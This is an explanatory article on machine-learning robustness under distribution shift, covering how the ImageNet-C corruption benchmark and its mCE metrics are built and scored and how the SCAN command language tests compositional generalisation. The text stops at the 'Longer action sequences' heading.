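# Distribution shift and compositional generalisation as tests of machine-learning robustness: ImageNet-C and SCAN

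## Testing a model on data unlike its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which people later test or use it. Models that do very well on new examples similar to their training data often do much worse after a shift. Researchers measure this drop with benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with a fixed scoring rule. Two widely used benchmarks are ImageNet-C and SCAN. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It is a set of photographs that a program has blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded, and a model has to name the object in each one. Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of commands such as "jump twice", in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A model has to translate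 each command into a sequence of actions, including commands that combine familiar words in ways not found in the training data. Correctly handling new combinations of known parts under known rules is called compositional generalisation.

### The same-distribution assumption

Most machine learning starts from a collection of examples with known answers. Practitioners split it at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the model's parameters, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. Because the split is random, it is reasonable to assume that both sets come from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, accuracy on the test set, called in-distribution accuracy, is a good estimate of how often the model will be right on further examples drawn in the same way. If a model gets 90 per cent of 10,000 independent test examples right, the standard error of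 this estimate is 0.3 percentage points.

A model's score on test data from the same distribution as its training data estimates its performance only on that distribution. The score is an average, so a model can do well while failing on every rare kind of input. Several rules can also give the same answers on all the usual inputs, so a high score is not enough to tell which rule the model has learned.

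Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so the network's high accuracy on those pictures did not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

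Position was a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not after a shift. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a shortcut in medical imaging. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. A random split of the original scans would not have exposed this, because the tokens would have been in the test set too.

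People looking at the stars and moons expect a rule based on shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from its data which rule was intended. When several rules fit the data, the one a model learns must depend on something else, such as its architecture or training procedure. These built-in assumptions are usually called inductive bias.

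### Kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for the input, such as an image, and Y for the correct label. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular input. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

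In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, which look different but are labelled the same way.

In label shift, the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a program that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and is in use when an outbreak begins. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it. Suppose 80 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy people cough. If 5 per cent of patients are sick, a coughing patient has the disease with a probability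 of about 30 per cent. If 30 per cent are sick, the probability is about 77 per cent. A program tuned to the first situation will miss many cases in the second, even though its model of the symptoms is still correct.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct label for the same input changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose correct names vary by region in the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness similarly change over time.

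Real shifts are often mixtures. A new hospital may have different scanners, a different share of sick patients and different habits of diagnosis. The distinctions still matter because correcting for a shift requires assuming that something has stayed the same. Knowing what causes what can help in choosing that assumption. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) connects covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms.

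Both ImageNet-C and SCAN are cases of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for the successor to ImageNet-C that it introduces. The definition also fits SCAN, since every command has one correct action sequence whether or not it was in the training set. A model can still lose accuracy under covariate shift, because training data show the relation only for the inputs they contain. For kinds of input missing from the training data, such as most of the commands that SCAN holds back, the model's answer depends on how it extends what it has learned, and two models with identical in-distribution accuracy can extend it differently.

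### The models and how they learn

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the version used in most research has 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's most likely class is wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.9 per cent. On clean photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an error of 43.5 per cent for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and 23.9 per cent for the later ResNet-50.

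Both of those are convolutional networks. Such a network passes small filters over the whole image, using the same weights at every position, and stacks many layers so that later ones respond to larger patterns. This design is an inductive bias, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it would have kept a network from using position to tell stars from moons. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as a sequence. It relies on attention, which computes for each patch how much information to take from every other patch, so it has fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised.

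SCAN requires a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one string of symbols into another, as in translation. Lake and Baroni tested models in which an encoder reads the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, which a decoder then uses to produce the actions one at a time. Both parts were recurrent networks, which use their own state from the previous step at each new step. Many later sequence-to-sequence models are transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence.

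Pretraining is a first round of training on a large body of general data. For language models, this usually means predicting the next word of a text. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round on data for a specific task, starting from the parameters that pretraining produced. A model trained in both rounds has two sets of training data, and whether a test counts as a distribution shift depends on both.

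### Systematicity and compositionality

The idea behind SCAN is older than the models it tests. Its classic statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 critique of connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that linguistic abilities come in families. No native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who has memorised the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" may have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They conceded that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but argued that grammar is not.

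They explained this by saying that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who has learned the pattern can handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". To account for meaning, they added a principle of compositionality, under which a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every expression that contains it. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions, because knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding the phrase.

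Baroni's later survey, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), shows how the principle works in SCAN. The phrase "x twice" means performing the action for x two times. A learner who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" should therefore understand "jump twice" without having heard it, whereas a learner who had only memorised phrases would have to learn it separately.

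Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must share their parts. In the networks they considered, each concept or proposition had its own node, and a network could have one node without having any other. Such a network could model a mind that draws conclusions from premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not from premises with two, four or six. Minds like that do not seem to exist. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, though a network might be the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

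Connectionists have answered in two ways, as Lake and Baroni (2023) note in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Some doubt that people are as systematic as the argument requires. Lake and Baroni's experiment gives this some support. Participants who learned an invented language from 14 examples gave the strictly rule-based answer 80.7 per cent of the time, which is far above chance but well short of perfect. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can, however, attribute the errors to lapses of attention or memory.

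The other response is that better networks can be systematic. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, taken as it stands, would rule out compositional meaning in every network. That includes networks that implement a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted were possible. He traced the mistake to their choice of example, in which each concept has its own fixed node. Such a network can only switch on "John", "loves" and "the girl" together, so it represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" identically. If a concept is instead a pattern spread over many units, the pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence, and the network can represent the two sentences differently. Chalmers added that this makes compositional representation possible but does not guarantee it.

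Researchers dispute how much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge remains. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, thinks recent networks have greatly weakened it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the challenge is to explain systematicity, not just to produce systematic behaviour. They imagine a language with just four sentences. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four rather than only three. This limits what SCAN can contribute to the philosophical debate, although behaviour is what matters for engineering. SCAN can show that a network's behaviour is not systematic, as when it fails on "jump twice", but a network's success may leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question unanswered.

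### What ImageNet-C and SCAN have in common

ImageNet-C and SCAN both change the statistics of the input while keeping the correct answer well defined. An image in ImageNet-C keeps the label of the clean photograph from which it was made, and SCAN's rules assign exactly one action sequence to every command. Under concept shift, a model's answer might be wrong only because the labels had changed, but that can't explain errors on these benchmarks. However, heavy fog in an ImageNet-C image can hide an object so well that the label can be justified only by the original photograph.

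The training data do not force a learner to reach the intended answer, even when that answer is well defined. Baroni observes that a learner who has seen "jump" only on its own, but every other verb in longer commands, could reasonably conclude that "jump" does not combine with other words. A low score on ImageNet-C or SCAN means that the model extended its data differently from the way people intended, not necessarily that it reasoned badly from the evidence.

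Neither benchmark uses adversarial examples, the inputs that come to mind for many researchers when they hear the word "robustness". An adversarial example is a clean image plus a small distortion that someone has computed in order to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich set out the difference in terms of what each score measures. For a classifier f:

- in-distribution accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an example drawn from the original distribution;
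- corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c that does not depend on f;
- adversarial robustness is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is the worst possible change smaller than some budget b.

Corruption robustness measures a model's average-case performance, while adversarial robustness measures its worst case. SCAN also measures average-case performance. Its grammar and its split into training and test commands fix the test before anyone runs a model, so no one searches for commands on which a particular network fails. The score is the share of test commands the model gets right.

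A classifier can correctly label nearly all randomly noisy copies of a photograph and still fail on one carefully computed change too small for a person to notice. A classifier that resists every change up to some tiny size may still fail in fog, which alters most pixels by far more. Which kind of robustness matters depends on whether anyone is choosing the inputs to cause a mistake, as spammers do to get past a spam filter. A camera on a wet road has to cope with weather instead. The two kinds of robustness overlap to some extent. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, still made a network's predictions considerably steadier under small everyday changes to an image.

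## How ImageNet-C is built and scored

### Making the corrupted images

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing rather than training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program that degrades each photograph in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The last column of the table gives AlexNet's error on each corruption, averaged over the five severities.

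| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | A photograph taken in low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation due to the discrete nature of light | 89.4 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors in the image data | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A picture out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Glass blur | A view through frosted glass | 82.6 |
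| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78.6 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera moving quickly towards the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog in front of the object | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changes in daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Unusual lighting | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching or squeezing of small regions | 64.6 |
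| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Damage from heavy file compression | 60.7 |

Most of these corruptions are short calculations on pixel values. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the code, including the settings for each severity. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every colour value, with a standard deviation that rises from 8 per cent of the full brightness range at severity 1 to 38 per cent at severity 5. Impulse noise sets 3 per cent of colour values to their minimum or maximum at severity 1 and 27 per cent at severity 5. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a surrounding disc, whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random between two rounds of ordinary blurring.

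The weather effects take more steps. The program makes fog by generating a random cloud pattern and adding it to the photograph. It makes frost by blending in a random crop from a picture of frost. It makes snow by scattering flecks over the image, smearing them into streaks and whitening the scene behind them. Because of this randomness, two images with the same corruption and severity differ in detail, as real weather does.

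The digital effects are simpler still. To reduce contrast, the program shrinks each pixel's difference from the image's average colour to 40 per cent of its original size at severity 1 and 5 per cent at severity 5. To pixelate a photograph, it reduces the width and height to between 60 and 25 per cent of the original and then enlarges the result.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every corrupted image as a lightly compressed JPEG file, which added slight compression damage to the intended corruption. This makes the test noticeably harder. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports results for Inception v3, a convolutional network, with and without the extra compression. The network classified 40.3 per cent of defocused images correctly when the program blurred them in memory, but 31.1 per cent when they came from the stored files. Compression can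 also change which of two networks scores higher. At severity 3 of the contrast corruption, an Inception v3 trained on noisy images was 6.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version on images corrupted in memory, but 0.4 points more accurate on the stored files.

For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats stored and freshly generated corruptions as separate tests. The benchmark's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly favour the stored files so that everyone tests on identical images.

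ImageNet-C has four further corruptions for researchers to use while they are still choosing a model's settings. Speckle noise tends to be stronger in brighter pixels. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving less weight to those further away. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturation makes colours stronger or weaker. Versions of the benchmark for smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-C, are quicker to run but a poor substitute. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

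### Corruption error and relative corruption error

To test a classifier, researchers measure its top-1 error on clean photographs and then on each corruption at each severity. They could simply average the 75 corrupted results, but the corruptions differ greatly in difficulty. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3 per cent of images with impulse noise and 56.5 per cent of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors. Let E(f, c, s) be the error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

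CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and a lower score is better.

A network can get a low mCE because corruption does it little harm, or just because it is better at recognising objects in general. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error, based on how much the error rises above its level on clean photographs:

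Relative CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5) − 5 · E(f, clean)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5) − 5 · E(AlexNet, clean)]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. The following example for one corruption uses the real clean errors of AlexNet and ResNet-50 but invented errors on corrupted images.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
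| AlexNet | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
| Newer model | 23.9 | 35 | 48 | 62 | 77 | 88 | 310 |

The newer model's corruption error is 310/395, or 78.5 per cent. The relative version first subtracts five times each model's clean error, which leaves 310 − 119.5 = 190.5 for the newer model and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5 for AlexNet, a ratio of 107.3 per cent. The newer model is clearly better than AlexNet on corruption error but slightly worse on the relative version.

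Both results are correct. The newer model's error rate is 19.6 percentage points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and, on average, 17 points lower on corrupted ones, so corruption narrows its lead. A relative corruption error above 100 always means that the lead over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones.

A model can improve on mCE while getting worse on relative mCE if its clean error falls by more than its error on corrupted images. For example, ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, has a lower mCE (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). The two scores can also differ widely on a single corruption. For JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77 and a relative corruption error of 132.

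Someone choosing a classifier will usually care more about how often it is wrong than about how far its performance drops, which favours mCE. Relative mCE can also be misleading on its own. A classifier that guesses at random is as inaccurate on clean images as on corrupted ones, so its relative mCE is a perfect 0, while its mCE would be about 129.

### The first results

The networks in the next table were trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. VGG is an older family of convolutional networks. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later families, related to ResNet, that combine more intermediate features. Within each family, a higher number means a larger network.

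| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better accuracy in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed. A plain average over the 15 corruptions, calculated from their published figures without dividing by AlexNet's errors, supports the same conclusion. Corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5 per cent on clean images to about 79 per cent (35 points),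 and ResNet-50's from 23.9 to about 61 per cent (37 points).

In the lower rows, however, DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE, so its advantage under corruption cannot come from clean accuracy. Multigrid and MSDNet, which process an image at several scales at once, also have lower mCEs than ResNet-50, at 73.3 and 73.6, despite slightly higher clean errors. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 lowered the clean error by 1.9 points and the mCE by 6. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried small networks, on the theory that simpler models might generalise better, and found them slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. Later researchers used the term "effective robustness" for accuracy under a shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

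Hendrycks and Dietterich also called the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", though ImageNet-C has no human scores. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected human scores from 7,718 online participants in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. None of the networks tested matched human accuracy across the full range from intact to unrecognisable images, and the gap was widest for blur. However, the best three beat people on images that Gaussian noise had almost destroyed. The remaining gap is more striking because the brief display put the participants at some disadvantage.

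### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

A classifier is also unreliable if its prediction changes when the image hardly does, and mCE does not measure this. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to test for it. Each sequence in ImageNet-P has more than 30 frames made from one ImageNet photograph. In one kind of sequence, the photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The ten kinds of change are two types of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, position, rotation, tilt and scale.

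The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier gives different answers. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP(f) = (number of neighbouring pairs with different answers) / [m · (n − 1)]

Noise sequences are an exception. Their frames do not follow one another in time, so the score compares each noisy frame with the clean photograph that starts the sequence.

ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6 per cent when the scale of the image changed. Over 30 frames, its answer therefore changed more than four times on average, although neighbouring frames look almost the same. Dividing ResNet-18's flip probability by AlexNet's, which was 23.5 per cent, gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66 per cent for scale. The mean flip rate, averaged over the ten kinds of change, was 72.8 per cent for ResNet-18, 58.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 43.2 per cent for ResNeXt-101.

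The two benchmarks do not always rank networks in the same order. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower mean flip rate, 66.9 against 72.8. Unlike mCE, the flip rate does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that answered "toucan" to every image would have a flip rate of zero.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

A network trained on the 15 corruptions can learn to handle them without getting better at handling anything else. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a model copes with corruptions that are new to it, as people do when they see an unfamiliar photo filter. They therefore let researchers train on ImageNet and any other data they like, but discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to say so clearly. Their 2018 draft ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions.

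The rule still allows ordinary cropping and mirroring of training images, as well as distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. In uniform noise, every random amount within a fixed range is equally likely, whereas in Gaussian noise small amounts are more likely. The participants in the study by Shen and colleagues did about equally well with both kinds, so one is hardly new to a network trained on the other. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found a strong correlation between performance on a corruption and its similarity to the distortions used in training. Several recent training methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. A model that follows the rule can therefore still get part of its score from training on distortions very similar to those in the test.

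Allowing any other training data leaves a second gap. Some internet images are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, so a very large training set of such images may unintentionally include many of the test's corruptions. LAION-C uses more unusual distortions for this reason.

### Weights, yardstick, severities and frequencies

Every corruption type counts for one fifteenth of the mCE, but some types are similar. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured this overlap by training copies of a network on one corruption each and testing how much this helped with every other corruption. Training on one kind of noise helped a great deal with the other kinds, and the corruptions that damage fine texture also overlapped considerably. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation overlapped the most, and together they make up eight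 fifteenths of the score.

Laugros and colleagues then examined four networks with better ImageNet-C scores than a standard ResNet-50. Their average corruption error was 10 to 22 points lower than the standard network's on those eight corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven. The researchers attributed this difference to the benchmark's imbalance, because developers had used ImageNet-C to judge their methods. Noise and blur may also be easier to train against, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. The benchmark also misses some kinds of corruption. Three of the four networks did worse than the standard one when a plain border or a plain square covered part of the image. With the square, the network with the lowest ImageNet-C errors had a corruption error of 72, against 63 for the standard ResNet-50.

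An average can also hide a few severe failures among many harmless changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 types of image change to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On one set of questions, roughly two thirds or more of the mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point for each model. The worst changes, such as crude enlargement of the image, lowered it by up to 34 points.

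Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts towards the mCE. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 as its baseline, notes that dividing by a fixed network's errors cannot change the order of models on any single corruption. The order on the average can change because AlexNet makes fewer errors on altered brightness than on impulse noise, so a one-point improvement on brightness lowers the mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. Suppose two models are identical except that the first has an error rate 10 points lower on brightness and the second has one 15 points lower on impulse noise. The first gets the better mCE, although the second makes fewer errors overall.

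The effect is larger for relative mCE, which divides by the rise in AlexNet's error. This rise is 49 points for impulse noise but only 13 for brightness, so a point of error on brightness counts almost four times as much. A small denominator can also give one corruption a large effect on the average. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, which alone raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

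Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline could replace AlexNet, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average of errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports this plain average beside mCE, so readers can see whether the weighting matters. Scores that use different baselines are not comparable. For example, *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a VGG network. One of its models is more than 97 per cent accurate on clean characters but has an mCE of 1.85, or 185 per cent, which would be worse than random guessing on ImageNet-C.

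Severity levels are another source of arbitrariness, because Hendrycks and Dietterich set them by hand, separately for each corruption. The settings in YAMLE's copy of the code do not always form a simple scale. For the elastic transformation, severities 1 and 2 mainly skew the whole image and bend large areas, whereas the higher levels mainly distort fine detail. The same level is also not equally hard across corruptions, as AlexNet's errors show. Saxena and colleagues, who set their own levels, found that mild glass blur lowered vision-language models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

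Shen and colleagues compared the severity levels with a measure of how much visual information survives in an image. For nine corruption types, including Gaussian blur from the development set, the five levels covered only 33 to 59 per cent of the range from no visible change to complete loss. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C had almost no images in the milder half of the range. When the researchers spread their test evenly over the full range, some networks changed rank.

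*SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C's corruptions to study image representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. Setting levels by a measure of image similarity would be more systematic, but it does not make different corruptions equally difficult at the same level. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) calibrated their corruptions this way and tested three classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts. At severity 5, accuracy was 5 to 9 per cent with Gaussian noise and 47 to 54 per cent when patches covered parts of the image.

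The benchmark also lacks data on how often each corruption occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by their approximate real-world frequency, but mCE weights all 15 equally. Snow, frost and fog therefore make up a fifth of the score even for a camera used only inside a warehouse. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing weights to suit where a model is used, such as giving heavy snow more weight in the Arctic.

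The share of clean images affects overall error even more. ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C is about 61 per cent, but this would be its overall error only if every image were corrupted. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of images were corrupted in the benchmark's proportions and the rest were clean, its overall error would be about 26 per cent, only two points above its error on clean photographs.

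## How SCAN is built and what its first tests found

SCAN avoids ImageNet-C's difficulties with weights and severity levels. A small grammar generates every command and a short list of rules defines its meaning, so the designer's main choice is which commands to keep out of the training set. The same kind of network can score almost 100 per cent or almost zero, depending on that choice.

### The commands and their meanings

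SCAN first appeared in a 2017 draft, Lake and Baroni's *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*. The name stands for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks". The CommAI tasks were an earlier, more complicated set of exercises.

The language has 13 words. Four are verbs that each stand for one action ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"). "Turn" has no action of its own and always needs a direction. The other eight words are "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". A model can output six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, and LTURN and RTURN (quarter turns to the left and right). A basic command together with its action, such as "jump" and JUMP, is a primitive.

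The next table gives the rules for "left". Those for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| verb + left | Turn left, then do the action | "jump left": LTURN JUMP |
| verb + opposite left | Turn left twice, then do the action | "jump opposite left": LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| verb + around left | Turn left and do the action, four times over | "jump around left": LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
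| turn left, turn opposite left, turn around left | One, two or four left turns | "turn opposite left": LTURN LTURN |
| x twice, x thrice | Do x two or three times | "jump left twice": LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| x and y | Do x, then y | "walk and jump": WALK JUMP |
| x after y | Do y, then x | "walk after jump": JUMP WALK |

Take the command "jump around left after jump twice". The rule for "after" divides it into "jump around left" and "jump twice", and puts the actions for "jump twice" first. "Jump" means JUMP, so "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. "Jump around left" means LTURN JUMP four times. The complete answer has ten actions:

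JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP

The grammar also rules out ambiguities that English allows. "Twice" and "thrice" apply only to the phrase just before them, so "walk and jump twice" means WALK JUMP JUMP, not WALK JUMP WALK JUMP. A command can contain only one "and" or "after". The grammar has no recursion, so no rule can apply again to its own output, which makes the language finite.

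SCAN's rules allow 20,910 commands. The four verbs can stand alone. Each verb, and also "turn", can combine with two directions in three ways (plain, "opposite" and "around"), which adds 30 phrases for a total of 34. Each of these can occur once, "twice" or "thrice", making 102. A command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910. Commands have up to nine words and need up to 48 actions, as in "jump around left thrice and run around right thrice".

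Different commands can share an action sequence. "Turn left twice" and "turn opposite left" both mean LTURN LTURN.

A model gets credit only if its whole output matches the correct sequence, which is a strict rule for long commands. A model that chose each action correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get 98 per cent of two-action commands right but only 62 per cent of 48-action commands. Random guessing would score close to zero.

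### The networks

Lake and Baroni tested three types of recurrent network. A simple recurrent network recalculates its whole internal state at every word. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep. They tried each type with one or two layers, five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and three rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They also tried each version with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's states from every word of the command rather than only the final state.

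These options give 180 configurations. Lake and Baroni trained each one five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Each run consisted of 100,000 steps. At each step, the network received one command, produced an action sequence and adjusted its parameters according to the errors.

The best configuration across all the experiments was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, heavy dropout and no attention. It got more than 99.5 per cent of its training commands right in each of the main experiments, so poor learning of those commands does not explain its failures on new ones.

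Lake and Baroni also report the highest score that any of the 180 configurations reached on each test. Selecting a configuration by its test score tends to overstate its performance, so these figures are best read as generous estimates of what such networks could do under this training procedure.

### Random splits

The simplest test divides the commands at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. It serves as the same-distribution baseline, as clean photographs do in ImageNet-C. The best configuration on this test got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right, and the network that performed best overall got 99.7 per cent. Simple recurrent networks without attention were the exception, getting at most 1.5 per cent right, but they did equally badly on their training commands.

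A training set of 80 per cent is large, so Lake and Baroni retrained the overall-best network on smaller shares. With 1 per cent of the commands, about 210 examples, it got about 5 per cent of new commands right. It got about 54 per cent right with 2 per cent of the commands, and about 93 per cent right with 4 per cent, which is fewer than 850 of the 20,910 commands.

However, the test commands in a random split contain little that is new. Baroni gives the example of "look around left twice and jump right twice", a test command whose two halves both occur in training, alone and joined to other phrases. Under the 80 per cent split, each of the 102 phrases occurs in roughly 325 training commands. Even when training covered only 2 per cent of the language, every phrase in the test commands also occurred in training, about eight times on average. The network had to join familiar halves in new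 pairs, which it could do without knowing how the words inside each half combine.

### Longer action sequences

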